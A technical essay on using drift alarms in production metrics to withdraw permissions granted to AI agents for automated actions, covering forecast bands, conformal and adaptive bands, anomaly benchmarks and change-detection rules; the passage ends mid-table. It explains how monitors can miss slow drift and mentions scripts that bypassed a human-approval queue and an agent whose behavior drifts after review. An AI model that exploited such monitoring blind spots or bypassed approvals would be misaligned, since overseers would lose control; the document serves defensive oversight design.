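# Drift in production metrics as a signal that a licensed automated action has become unsafe

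## Licensed actions, monitored metrics and drift alarms

A licensed automated action is one that an organization lets software carry out without asking a person first, because the action proved safe under the conditions of the time. Drift monitoring is meant to detect when those conditions have changed enough to matter. Software measures a production metric, compares each reading with a forecast, and raises an alarm when the reading falls outside the expected range. The technique is based on the control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed in 1924 for separating the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from variation with a new cause. In factories, engineers responded to an alarm by looking for that cause. When an alarm automatically withdraws a permission, it takes effect before anyone has investigated, so knowing what the alarm is evidence of is much more important.

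### The license

For example, an agent, a program in which an AI model chooses what to do next, might restart failed server processes 20 times an hour on average. This agent would hold a *license*, a recorded permission to carry out one *action class* without prior human approval, under stated conditions and on stated evidence. An action class is a defined type of action that the organization permits or forbids as a unit. The record must also name the person who granted the permission and the fallback, which is what happens to failed processes once the permission ends.

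The action class is deliberately narrow. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compares restarts with credential rotation, which replaces the passwords and keys that other programs depend on. A restart changes short-lived state, and another restart can often undo the change, but a bad rotation can lock operators out of the systems they need to fix it. Hundreds of successful restarts are therefore not evidence that rotation is safe, so each class needs its own record.

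That record should count a restart as successful only if the service became healthy, not merely because the command finished without an error, and it should include proposals that people rejected as well as actions that were executed. Sample size also matters. Nine good outcomes in ten and ninety in a hundred are both 90%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the small sample and from 83% to 94% for the large one. This is a minor problem for restarts because they are frequent. A week yields 3,360 of them, and if none did damage, the true damage rate is very probably below 0.09%, provided the coming weeks resemble that one. Jarmak points out that for rare actions with grave failures, a deployment may never collect enough observations, and then even a record with no failures is not enough to justify a license.

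*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a working license of this kind for an agent that runs sample injections on a laboratory instrument. A person approves the objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget once. Within those bounds, the agent submits samples, analyzes results and repeats failed measurements, but it cannot approve its own campaign or exceed the budget. People can revoke its permission to execute at any moment, and the revocation takes effect before its next state-changing action. However, their stop control does not interrupt an injection already under way. Actions waiting in a queue can also run after the permission behind them has been revoked. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes stamping each approved action with the version number of its permission, so that a gate at the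 last step can reject any action whose version is out of date.

A license can be withdrawn partly or fully. *Demotion* moves the action class from automatic execution to execution after human approval, so the agent proposes a restart and the engineer on call accepts or refuses. *Suspension* stops the class altogether until someone has reviewed it, and engineers restart processes by hand in the meantime. *Reinstatement* restores the license on new evidence. Losing a license can be easier than regaining it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent gains autonomy on a skill only with a measured record and a recorded human authorization. The agent loses that autonomy automatically when people have to correct too many of its outputs, and regains it only by meeting the full criteria again with a fresh authorization.

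A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) admit a new automated procedure only after a probe confirms that the older procedure it would fall back on still runs. An audit of a human-approval queue built by Jarmak showed that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so actions could bypass the person who was supposed to decide on them. Demoting an automated action to a queue like that would require human approval in name but would not reduce the risk.

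### How a license goes bad while the software stays the same

Automatic restarts are older than AI agents, and operators know how they become harmful. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server processes, documents its restart mechanism in *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*. By default, it checks each process every ten seconds and restarts it after three consecutive failures. This helps when a process is deadlocked, meaning it is still running but can make no progress, but it can do damage under heavy load. A process that is merely slow fails its checks, the restart takes it out of service, and the remaining processes take on its work. With ten equal servers, losing one gives each remaining server 11% more work, and losing two gives each 25% more. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* uses the term cascading failure for this positive feedback, in which the failure of one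 overloaded server makes the next failure more likely.

Dependencies can have the same effect. *Liveness Probes are Dangerous*, a practitioner's post, warns that if the health check queries an outside database, one brief failure in that database restarts every container (packaged server process). Both warnings come from people with first-hand knowledge of these systems, but neither includes a measurement of how often the problem occurs.

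Traffic and users also change. In *AI in SRE*, Google's account of AI in its own operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of the load balancer. This may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk during a regional traffic peak, so Google assesses each proposed action against current conditions, in addition to using graded levels of autonomy. In a pilot for *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja switched the requests to an unfamiliar topic without changing the generating model or its policy. The mean quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770, and it rose to 0.905 when they switched to another policy. The pilot used 40 prompts and a language model as the judge, with no confidence intervals, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't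 measure its usual size.

A supplier may also replace the model behind the agent while the organization's own code stays the same. In Jarmak's view, a track record describes one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software, and changing any of them reopens the question that the record had settled. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, gives the example of a model upgrade, which should trigger automatic demotion if a monitored metric then passes its threshold. An agent that accumulates memory can change its behavior even without an upgrade. An essay published by O'Reilly imagines a research agent that passes review and six weeks later, with no new release, draws on different sources with too much confidence. Replacing the agent with a fixed script would solve only this last problem. A script cannot detect that its surroundings have changed, and it repeats its errors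 exactly.

In all these cases, the evidence has become less relevant. Shajari points out that test results can remain *valid*, meaning they accurately record what happened, but stop being *applicable* because an assumption behind them no longer holds. The record of 3,360 clean restarts is still accurate, but if they happened at half of today's load, they support today's license weakly or not at all, and we can conclude this without finding any fault in the agent.

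### The metric and its alarms

The metric in the restart example is the hourly share of requests that fail. Its forecast is 1.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, so a *forecast band* of three standard deviations on either side runs from 0.70% to 1.30%. The *residual* is the observed value minus the forecast, divided by the standard deviation. An hour in which 1.45% of requests fail has a residual of 4.5.

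Suppose the next two hourly readings are 1.02% and 0.97%. The 1.45% was then an *outlier*, a single odd reading, perhaps from one customer's broken program. *Drift* is a lasting change in the metric's distribution. If the mean moves to 1.20% and stays there, with the same spread, about five readings in six still fall inside the band, so a metric can drift for hours before a reading falls outside it. Even without drift, if the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, about one hourly reading in 370 falls outside the band by chance, or one every fifteen days.

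An alarm set off by that chance reading is a *false alarm*, meaning that no change of the kind the operator is looking for caused it. If the operator wants to hear only about unsafe restarts, an alarm caused by a real but harmless change in traffic is also false. *Detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm. If a database upgrade at noon makes restarts dangerous and the alarm comes at six, the delay is six hours, or about 120 restarts, which is a better measure of the damage.

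A *harmful shift* is drift that raises the error or loss of the licensed action above an agreed limit, for example when more than 2% of restarts make matters worse. The band describes what is usual and is not based on this limit, which an organization has to set separately.

### Inputs, behavior and outcomes

Metrics differ in how close they are to that limit. Some track the inputs to the action, such as request load, database response time or the number of crash reports. These give the earliest warning because they are available before the agent acts, but they also change for many harmless reasons. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that statistical anomalies in noisy production systems do not always correspond to any effect on users, and that a feature launch or an ordinary traffic shift can easily look like a failure in monitoring data.

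Other metrics track the action's own behavior, such as restarts per hour, the share of processes that the agent restarts twice within ten minutes, and the tools it calls. Behavior is easy to record but can look normal while the work is wrong. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja used fixed scripts instead of a reasoning model to answer repeated database questions, and a guard decided which questions a script could handle. The guard wrongly admitted 2.6% of natural rephrasings and 26% of questions near the limit of what a script could handle. Comparing execution traces could not have caught 11 of 13 such failures at any threshold. The traces recorded which tools a program called but not the values it passed to them, so the right call with the wrong value looked normal. The same kind of trace would also look normal if the agent restarted the wrong server.

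Outcome metrics, such as the share of restarted processes that are healthy ten minutes later, measure the risk most directly, but they arrive late and someone has to judge them. If human correction rates are used instead, a fall may mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking. Approval rates can also mislead. If a reviewer fixes the target of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would hit the wrong target if left alone.

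The share of failed requests is both an input and an outcome metric. It is an input because failures prompt restarts, and an outcome because bad restarts cause failures, though only a small part of the total. Suppose the service receives a million requests an hour and each bad restart loses 500 of them. At the 2% limit, the agent makes 0.4 bad restarts an hour. If the rate rises fivefold to 10%, it makes two an hour, and the extra 800 failures raise the metric from 1.00% to 1.08%. That is still well inside the band, so a stable metric is weak evidence that the license is still sound.

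### From an alarm to a smaller permission

The case for withdrawing a license on a drift alarm rests on four statements, each of which is supposed to support the next:

1. The metric left its band.
2. The conditions under which the license was safe have changed.
3. The risk of the licensed action has risen.
4. The permission should shrink.

Any of them can be false. The metric may have left its band only because the way it is measured changed. If a logging update begins to count every retried request as a failure, the reading jumps to 1.40% although users notice nothing. An accurate reading may also fall outside the band by chance, as happens in one hour in 370. Conditions may have changed without making restarts less safe, as when a new feature attracts badly formed requests that the servers correctly refuse. Even if the risk has risen, withdrawal may make things worse. Demotion gives the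 engineer on call a decision to make every three minutes, more often in an outage, and if deadlocks caused the rise in failures, restarts are needed to clear them.

These doubts compound. If each statement holds for 80% of the alarms where the earlier ones hold, the whole argument is sound for about 41% of alarms.

Shajari models a similar chain. A change in the agent's circumstances can affect which evidence still applies, then which claims that evidence supports, and finally the permission. The chain stops wherever a fresh evaluation finds nothing changed. Drift signals may count as evidence but "should not themselves be treated as authorization decisions". Shajari requires less than the four statements do, because permission can be withdrawn once the applicable evidence no longer shows that the risk is acceptable, even if nobody has shown that the risk has risen. This lower standard leads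 to earlier withdrawals and more unnecessary ones. Shajari's tests on a simulated trading system confirm that the software narrows and restores permissions as designed, but they don't establish whether doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

Which standard to adopt depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability, after an alarm, that the action has become unsafe; *H* the harm that demotion would prevent if it has; and *C* the loss from demoting a safe action. Demotion is worthwhile when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *C*, demotion is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10%. Another restart can often undo a bad one, so for restarts *H* may be no larger than *C*, and the operator should then demote only if the action is more likely unsafe than safe. The operator can also restrict the action without fully demoting it,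 for example by capping restarts per hour or banning them at peak load. The O'Reilly essay, which accepts that some drift is legitimate adaptation, recommends closer monitoring for small deviations and suspension only for severe ones.

How often the four statements hold in practice is an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it. Mathematical results establish how quickly a detector can respond at a given rate of false alarms, provided the readings meet the theorem's assumptions. In experiments with planted shifts, researchers alter the data themselves and know whether errors rose, so they can test whether changed conditions lead to higher risk, but the shifts they choose may not resemble those that occur in service. Simulations can compare rules for demotion and reinstatement over thousands of runs and count both the harm and the losses from stopping,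 but the results depend on the model used. Replays of past data test a rule on changes that really happened, but they cannot show how events would have gone had the rule been in force. Operators' own reports describe what companies run, often with figures that outsiders cannot check. Records of real halts and failures document actual harm and actual losses from stopping, but they seldom cover the uneventful days in between, which are needed to calculate a rate.

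## How a forecast band is built and how it can hide a slow change

In the restart example, the forecast of 1.00% and the standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points were given. In production, software has to estimate both from the metric's history, and it usually updates the estimates as new readings arrive. These updates keep the band accurate when traffic grows or users' habits change, but they can also make a slow deterioration part of the baseline.

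### From a metric's history to a band

Many metrics follow daily and weekly cycles, so the software removes these first. The share of failed requests, for example, might run 0.15 percentage points above its average on Mondays at nine, when people log in, and 0.10 points below it early on Sundays. The software averages past readings for each of the 168 hours of the week to find how far that hour usually differs from the overall average, then subtracts that difference from each reading. It forecasts the level that remains, perhaps as the mean of the past seven days, and adds the cycle back. If the level is 1.00%, the forecast is 1.15% for Monday at nine and 0.90% for early Sunday.

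Next, the software should estimate how far readings usually fall from the forecast, using readings that were not used to make it. With four weeks of history, each hourly average comes from only four readings, and each of them pulls the average toward itself. If the true standard deviation is 0.10 points, the errors on those four readings have a standard deviation of about 0.087, while the errors on new readings have one of about 0.112. A band set at three times the smaller standard deviation would produce a false alarm once in 50 new readings, compared with once in 370 if it were set at three times the larger one.

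Past outages can distort the estimate in the other direction. A single hour with 5% failures, in a week of otherwise ordinary readings, more than triples the standard deviation and raises the band's upper limit to almost 2%. Engineers can avoid this by using the median absolute deviation instead. This is the median distance of the readings from their median, and one extreme value barely changes it.

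Finally, the operator chooses the width. Three standard deviations on either side of the forecast give a band from 0.85% to 1.45% on Monday at nine and from 0.60% to 1.20% early on Sunday. A reading of 1.40% is within the band on Monday but 5 standard deviations above the forecast on Sunday.

### Three ways to set the width

Multiplying the standard deviation by three gives one false alarm in 370 readings only if the errors are normally distributed with constant spread. Monitoring data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. If the errors have the same standard deviation but follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, one reading in 72 falls outside the band.

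A forecasting model can also predict the limits directly, as quantiles. For an 80% band, it predicts one value that the next reading has a 10% chance of falling below and another that the reading has a 10% chance of exceeding. Such a band can be lopsided and can widen at busy hours. This method relies on training data that resemble the present.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested this on six pretrained forecasters, which are neural networks trained on large collections of unrelated series to forecast a new series without further training. On second-by-second traffic counts, the 80% bands of TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 missed close to the intended 20% of readings when forecasting ten seconds ahead. Over half an hour, they missed about 93% and 76% respectively. TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed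 within six points of the target at every horizon. A monitor that forecasts only the next reading avoids the worst of these failures. However, an alarm limit that should be crossed once in 370 readings depends on much rarer errors than an 80% band does. The test also covered traffic, electricity and share prices but no server metrics.

*Conformal prediction* sets the band's width from the forecaster's past errors. The software sets aside some past readings, computes the size of the forecast error on each, and sorts these errors. If there are 369 errors, it can extend the band above and below the forecast by the size of the largest one. The method assumes that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 369 old errors and the new one is equally probable. The new error then has one chance in 370 of being the largest, so the band misses one reading in 370. The errors need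 not be normal, and the forecaster need not be good, since a bad forecaster makes the band wider. The same procedure can correct quantile forecasts if the software measures how far past readings fell outside them.

Conformal prediction needs enough history. With only 99 past errors, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1%. It also requires past and new errors to be exchangeable, which is harder to satisfy. If the metric drifts away from the forecast, new errors tend to be larger than old ones, and the band misses more often than intended. These extra misses are a fault in a forecast, but a monitor can use them as its alarm.

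### Bands that correct themselves

Forecasters usually want to remove those additional misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do so by adjusting the target miss rate after every reading:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the operator's target miss rate, αₜ is the working rate that sets the width of the band at reading *t*, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the reading fell outside the band (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With those values, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next band, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next band, so nine hits cancel one miss.

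The method guarantees that the observed miss rate approaches the target α over time, whatever the data do. If the working rate falls below zero, the band becomes infinitely wide, so the next reading cannot miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the band is empty, so the next reading must miss and the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Because it is a running total of hits and misses, this also limits how far the observed miss rate can be from α. After *T* readings, the difference is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ), where α₁ is the starting rate. With the paper's settings this is 181/*T*, so the bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 readings, or about two years of hourly monitoring.

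*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the one available for exchangeable data, because coverage holds only on average over the whole stream. A program could meet a 90% target while ignoring the metric, by repeatedly making the band infinitely wide for nine readings and empty for the tenth. Exactly 90% of readings would fall inside, but the program would detect nothing. A real adaptive band does respond to the data, but the guarantee still ensures only that misses will return to their target rate, not that anyone will notice a change. An operator who sees the usual number of misses therefore cannot conclude that the metric has stayed where it was.

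Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and showed in detail four on which the non-adaptive version had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae. During the 2008 financial crisis, far too many readings fell outside the non-adaptive band, while the adaptive band kept its coverage near 90%. That is a success for forecasting volatility, but if a trading program had been licensed on the assumption of a calm market, the run of misses would have been the warning, and the adaptive band would have cut it short.

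Rare alarms make the difficulty worse. If the target is one miss in 370 and the step remains 0.005, a single miss pushes the working rate below zero, and the band stays infinitely wide for about 169 readings. An hourly monitor could not raise another alarm for a week after each one. A step of 0.0005 avoids this, but the bound would need 84 years of hourly readings to rule out a miss rate of twice the target, and even with the larger step it needs more than eight years.

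*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive method designed for alarms. It gives more weight to past errors that resemble the current ones. In one simulation, the forecast stayed at zero while the true mean jumped by one standard deviation every 500 readings, ending 11 standard deviations from the forecast. The method's scores stayed close to the correct probabilities for the *current* distribution, so it would flag roughly the same share of readings at the end as at the start. A band fitted to the first 100 readings was badly calibrated by the same measure, but it would have kept raising alarms. On real data, Martinez Gil and colleagues also observed that their method detects a transition and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they welcome because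 it reduces repeated alarms.

An adaptive band can still give a useful first alarm after a sudden change, but the operator has to keep that alarm active until someone reviews it. If software instead restored the license whenever the metric re-entered the band, it might do so only because the band had widened.

### A slow rise under a moving baseline

A slow change may not trigger even the first alarm. Suppose the share of failed requests rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, from 1.00% to 1.30% in a month. At a million requests an hour, that is 3,000 more failures an hour by the end of the month. If bad restarts cause all the added failures and each bad restart loses 500 requests, six more of the agent's 20 hourly restarts do damage than at the start of the month.

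Every midnight, the software re-centers the band on the mean of the past seven days. Those days are one to seven days back, four on average, so the center of the band lags the metric by four days. Once the rise has lasted a week, the residual averages 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 standard deviations and stays there. The upper limit is then 2.6 standard deviations above the metric's current mean, and the lower limit is 3.4 below it. With normal errors, a reading has a 0.47% + 0.03% = 0.50% chance of falling outside the band, so alarms come about once in 200 readings instead of once in 370.

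With hourly readings, the drift raises the average number of alarms from 1.9 to 3.6 a month. Few operators could tell the difference, because about one month in eight has four or more alarms even without drift. Meanwhile, the metric has moved three standard deviations, to the original edge of the band.

If the metric rises by *s* standard deviations a day and the window covers *w* days, the residual averages *s*(*w* + 1)/2. A longer window increases the lag and makes drift easier to see, but a slow enough drift can still go unnoticed. With 30 days, the same rise gives an average residual of 1.55, and about one reading in 14 falls outside the band. If the rise is only 0.02 standard deviations a day, which still amounts to three in five months, the residual averages 0.31 and only one reading in 250 falls outside.

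Re-estimating the spread hides more of the drift. Over 30 days, a rise of 0.1 a day increases the standard deviation of the raw readings from 1 to about 1.32. If the software uses this figure to set the band's width, alarms fall from one reading in 14 to about one in 130.

Conformal prediction can remove the signal altogether. Once the rise is steady, the errors all have the same distribution, with an average of 0.4, so they can be exchangeable even though the metric's values are not. If the software sets the band's width from errors made during the rise, the miss rate returns to one in 370, as the theorem guarantees, even if the metric climbs indefinitely. A more accurate forecaster, one that includes the trend in its forecasts, can also hide slow drift because it brings the average residual back to zero.

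### A frozen band beside the rolling one

The organization can instead freeze the band when it grants the license. If the metric rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, about one reading in 44 falls outside a frozen band after ten days, one in six after 20 days, and half after 30. A weekly rolling band would still give an alarm for one reading in 200 by then. A frozen band also suits a license because it records the conditions under which the organization collected its evidence.

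But legitimate growth produces the same figures, so a frozen band can trigger an alert while restarts remain as safe as before. A band built from four weeks in September also captures the weekly cycle but not the yearly one, so the holiday season may look like drift.

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on an AI agent and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a frozen baseline "will eventually flag every day as anomalous", which is right for any metric with lasting growth. AWS also claims that bands which evolve automatically catch gradual drift that static thresholds miss, but it offers no measurements to support this, and the claim is true only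 in some cases. A static limit of 5% failures would miss a rise to 1.30%, and a rolling band can catch a drift that is fast compared with its window. But a band with a weekly window would move with the slow rise described above and miss it, while a frozen band of ordinary width would catch it.

The two bands can run side by side because they detect different changes. The rolling band compares today's reading with last week's, so it responds to sudden changes even after the metric has settled at a new level. The frozen band compares today's reading with the level at licensing, so it responds to the total change since then. While nothing has changed, the bands have nearly the same center, so mostly the same chance readings fall outside both, and the second band adds few false alarms. Once the metric has grown legitimately, the frozen band's alarms add review work.

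If the engineer checks a fresh sample of restarts at that review and finds them as safe as before, the engineer has good reason to freeze a new band at the new level. If software re-freezes the band every month without such a check, a metric rising by 0.02 standard deviations a day never gets more than about 0.6 standard deviations from the center, so the frozen band works like a rolling one. Cumulative-sum charts, which add up small residuals over time, can detect slow drift sooner, but they too need a reference level that does not move with the metric.

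### What anomaly benchmarks measure

Researchers usually compare detectors on recorded series in which someone has marked the abnormal stretches. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular collections, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and the OMNI project, and found four problems:

- Many series are trivial. A single line of code could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series.
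- Anomalies are unrealistically common. In some NASA series, they make up more than half of the test data.
- Labels are wrong or arbitrary. A series of New York taxi rides has five labeled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label equally well.
- Many anomalies come near the end of a series, where recording stopped after a failure, so a program that always flags the last reading does well.

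The one-line result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it sounds, because Wu and Keogh used the correct labels to find the best settings for each series. Still, it shows that a very simple method can score highly on these series. Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections, but researchers still use them. For example, *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports scores on NASA data and on a server from the OMNI collection. On that server, the best new model had an F1 score of 0.62, while nine earlier methods scored between 0.20 and 0.56. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged readings that are truly abnormal, with recall, the share of abnormal readings that are flagged.

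The scoring can also mislead. Under *point adjustment*, a detector that flags one reading in an abnormal stretch of 100 gets credit for all 100. *PaAno* (2026) says that this practice and tuning the alarm threshold inflate scores. It instead uses TSB-AD, a newer benchmark with corrected labels and more realistic series. The benchmark's main measure, VUS-PR, summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and allows for small timing errors. A perfect score is 1.

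On the 350 single-metric test series of TSB-AD, the best pretrained model scores 0.59, the best neural network without pretraining 0.45, and the best earlier statistical method 0.44. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) reports 0.529 with a much simpler procedure, which computes up to ten statistics, such as the standard deviation, in a sliding window and measures how far each is from its median over the series. On the 64 web-service series it scored 0.534. These figures are weak evidence of how well the procedure would work for live alarms, because it scores each series as a whole and so uses readings from after the event.

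None of the ten statistics measures the level of the metric, and the procedure scored 0.238 on recordings of human activity, where shifts in level matter. When Attia El Hili and colleagues had a language model write new statistics for those data, including simple means and medians, the score rose to 0.513. A rolling band has a similar weakness because subtracting a recent mean removes most of a slow change in level before the data reach the detector.

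The comparison by Martinez Gil and colleagues is closer to live monitoring because their detector uses only past readings. They put three kinds of band around the same forecasts from pretrained models. The scores below are for the TiRex forecaster on two collections of web-service metrics, IOPS and WSD. Like VUS-PR, AUC-PR summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, but it lacks VUS-PR's tolerance for timing errors.

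| Band | IOPS: adjusted F1 | IOPS: AUC-PR | IOPS: VUS-PR | WSD: adjusted F1 | WSD: AUC-PR | WSD: VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 0.528 | 0.113 | 0.304 | 0.393 | 0.067 | 0.231 |
| Fixed conformal | 0.875 | 0.151 | 0.301 | 0.841 | 0.119 | 0.238 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.921 | 0.184 | 0.296 | 0.882 | 0.222 | 0.239 |

With point adjustment, the adaptive band has a far higher F1 score than the band that assumes normal errors. It also has a higher AUC-PR, though both bands score much lower on that measure, and the two are almost equal on VUS-PR. Martinez Gil and colleagues calculated the adjusted F1 scores with the best threshold for each series, which they chose using the labels. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, so these F1 scores are an upper limit on what the same detectors would achieve in service.

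Other results for pretrained models are mixed. On the live forecasting benchmark *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), they consistently beat statistical baselines across ten datasets, though Toto-1.0, a model designed for monitoring data, did consistently worse. *TelecomTS* (2025) found that pretrained models had difficulty telling real anomalies from the abrupt changes that are often normal in telecommunications networks, so a model that forecasts well will not necessarily raise reliable alarms.

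The test data may also overlap with the models' training data, because developers train the models on such large collections of series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) addresses this problem, known as information leakage. In the comparison by Martinez Gil and colleagues, a pretrained model called MOMENT had a VUS-PR of 0.394 on WSD, well above all three bands. Its training data included anomaly-detection datasets, so its advantage may come partly from training on similar series, or the same ones.

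These models also handle growth differently from simpler forecasters. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto continue a simple exponential curve poorly, and cites earlier work showing that pretrained models tend to pull forecasts toward the mean. If the share of failed requests kept growing exponentially, such a forecast would fall further behind, and the residual might eventually cross the limit. Legitimate exponential growth would set off the same alarm. A model that continued exponential curves well would follow both kinds of growth and raise no alarm for either.

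## Mathematical limits on false alarms and detection delay

Frozen and rolling baselines both need a rule for when residuals have been high enough for long enough to justify an alarm. A band checks each reading separately, so ten slightly high readings in a row don't trigger an alarm if each is within the band. Statisticians have studied more sensitive rules since the 1950s and have proved how quickly any rule can detect a change at a given rate of false alarms.

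### Two measures of false alarms

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form of the problem. The readings are independent draws from a distribution with density f₀ until an unknown moment, and from one with density f₁ afterwards. After each reading, a rule is applied to the readings so far to determine whether to raise an alarm. In the restart example, f₀ is the density of the residuals, which are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the share of failed requests rises from 1.00% to 1.10% and stays there, the mean residual becomes 1.

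The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of readings before an alarm when no change ever occurs. For the three-deviation band it is 370 hours, or about 24 false alarms a year. Individual runs vary widely, and about one in 16 ends in a false alarm within the first day. A few very long runs raise the mean above the median. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, a rule with a mean run of 370.4 readings had a median of 255.

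The *probability of false alarm* is the chance that a rule, run indefinitely, ever raises an alarm if nothing changes. For the band this probability is 1, and even one year without a false alarm is practically impossible.

No rule can combine a long average run length (ARL), a probability of false alarm below 5%, and a short delay no matter when the change comes. Suppose a rule detects a change within 20 hours at least half the time, however long it has been running and whatever the earlier readings were. Twenty hours of unchanged readings can look by chance like 20 hours of changed ones, so every such stretch carries some fixed chance of a false alarm, and over unlimited time a false alarm is certain. To keep the probability below 5% forever, a rule has to require stronger evidence the longer it runs, so it detects later changes more slowly.

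The operator of a monitor that runs for years therefore has to choose how to limit false alarms. If people can reverse a mistaken demotion within the hour, it makes sense to accept some false alarms and control how often they happen, which the ARL measures. If a single mistaken suspension would do serious damage, the operator may prefer to limit the chance of ever having one and accept longer detection delays.

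Delay also has more than one definition. Gary Lorden used the mean delay under the worst combination of change time and earlier readings. Moshe Pollak's measure also takes the worst change time but averages over the earlier readings, counting only runs with no false alarm before the change, so it is never larger than Lorden's.

### Four detection rules

Let *z*ₜ be the residual in hour *t*. The band is a *Shewhart rule*, which raises an alarm when

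|*z*ₜ| > 3

Xie and colleagues report that, among rules with the same ARL, a Shewhart rule is the most likely to catch a change on the first reading after it occurs. It is slow to find small changes because it ignores earlier readings. Engineers sometimes add conditions, such as an alarm after a long run of readings on one side of the forecast. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these conditions find small shifts sooner but make false alarms much more frequent.

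An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) combines each reading with the ones before it:

*w*ₜ = λ*z*ₜ + (1 − λ)*w*ₜ₋₁, starting from *w*₀ = 0

With λ = 0.2, the newest residual has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and so on. The rule raises an alarm when *w*ₜ is more than *L* standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation of *w*ₜ approaches √(λ/(2 − λ)) over time, so with *L* = 2.938 the limit approaches 0.98. If the average starts at zero, a single residual has to reach almost 5 to raise an alarm, but a run of residuals around 1.5 also raises one.

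The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the residuals after subtracting a reference value *k* from each, and starts again from zero whenever the total becomes negative:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The rule raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. A second sum, with −*z*ₜ in place of *z*ₜ, detects falls. Together, the two sums form a two-sided CUSUM.

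The reference value *k* follows from the *likelihood ratio* f₁(*z*)/f₀(*z*), which measures how much more likely a residual *z* is under the changed distribution than under the unchanged one. For a rise of δ standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is δ(*z* − δ/2), so a residual is evidence for the change if it is above δ/2 and against it if it is below. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, therefore recommends *k* = δ/2, or 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation.

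*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the cumulative sum to a simulated series whose mean rose by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The next five residuals were 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, all well below the limit of 3. With *k* = 0.5, the sum rose from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing a threshold of 5 on the fifth reading after the change.

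The last time the sum was zero is also an estimate of when the change began. Here that estimate is much too early, because the sum had been above zero for 11 readings, more than twice as long as the change had lasted. An engineer who used it to decide which restarts to re-examine would check about six hours of restarts from before the change, but would not miss any from after it.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic* works with the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

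*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) × f₁(*z*ₜ)/f₀(*z*ₜ), starting from *R*₀ = 0

The CUSUM keeps only the evidence for the starting time that makes a change look most probable, while this statistic adds the evidence for all possible starting times. Without a change, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so *R* grows by 1 per reading on average. The average value of *R* at the alarm therefore equals the average number of readings up to that point, which is the ARL. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, *R* is at least 1,000 at every alarm, so the ARL is also at least 1,000.

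### A rise of one standard deviation

The figures below, calculated in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, are the mean number of hours to an alarm when readings are hourly, as in the restart example. The EWMA has λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, and the two-sided CUSUM has *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-deviation band | EWMA | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
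|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ARL) | 370.4 | 465.5 | 465.4 | 430.4 |
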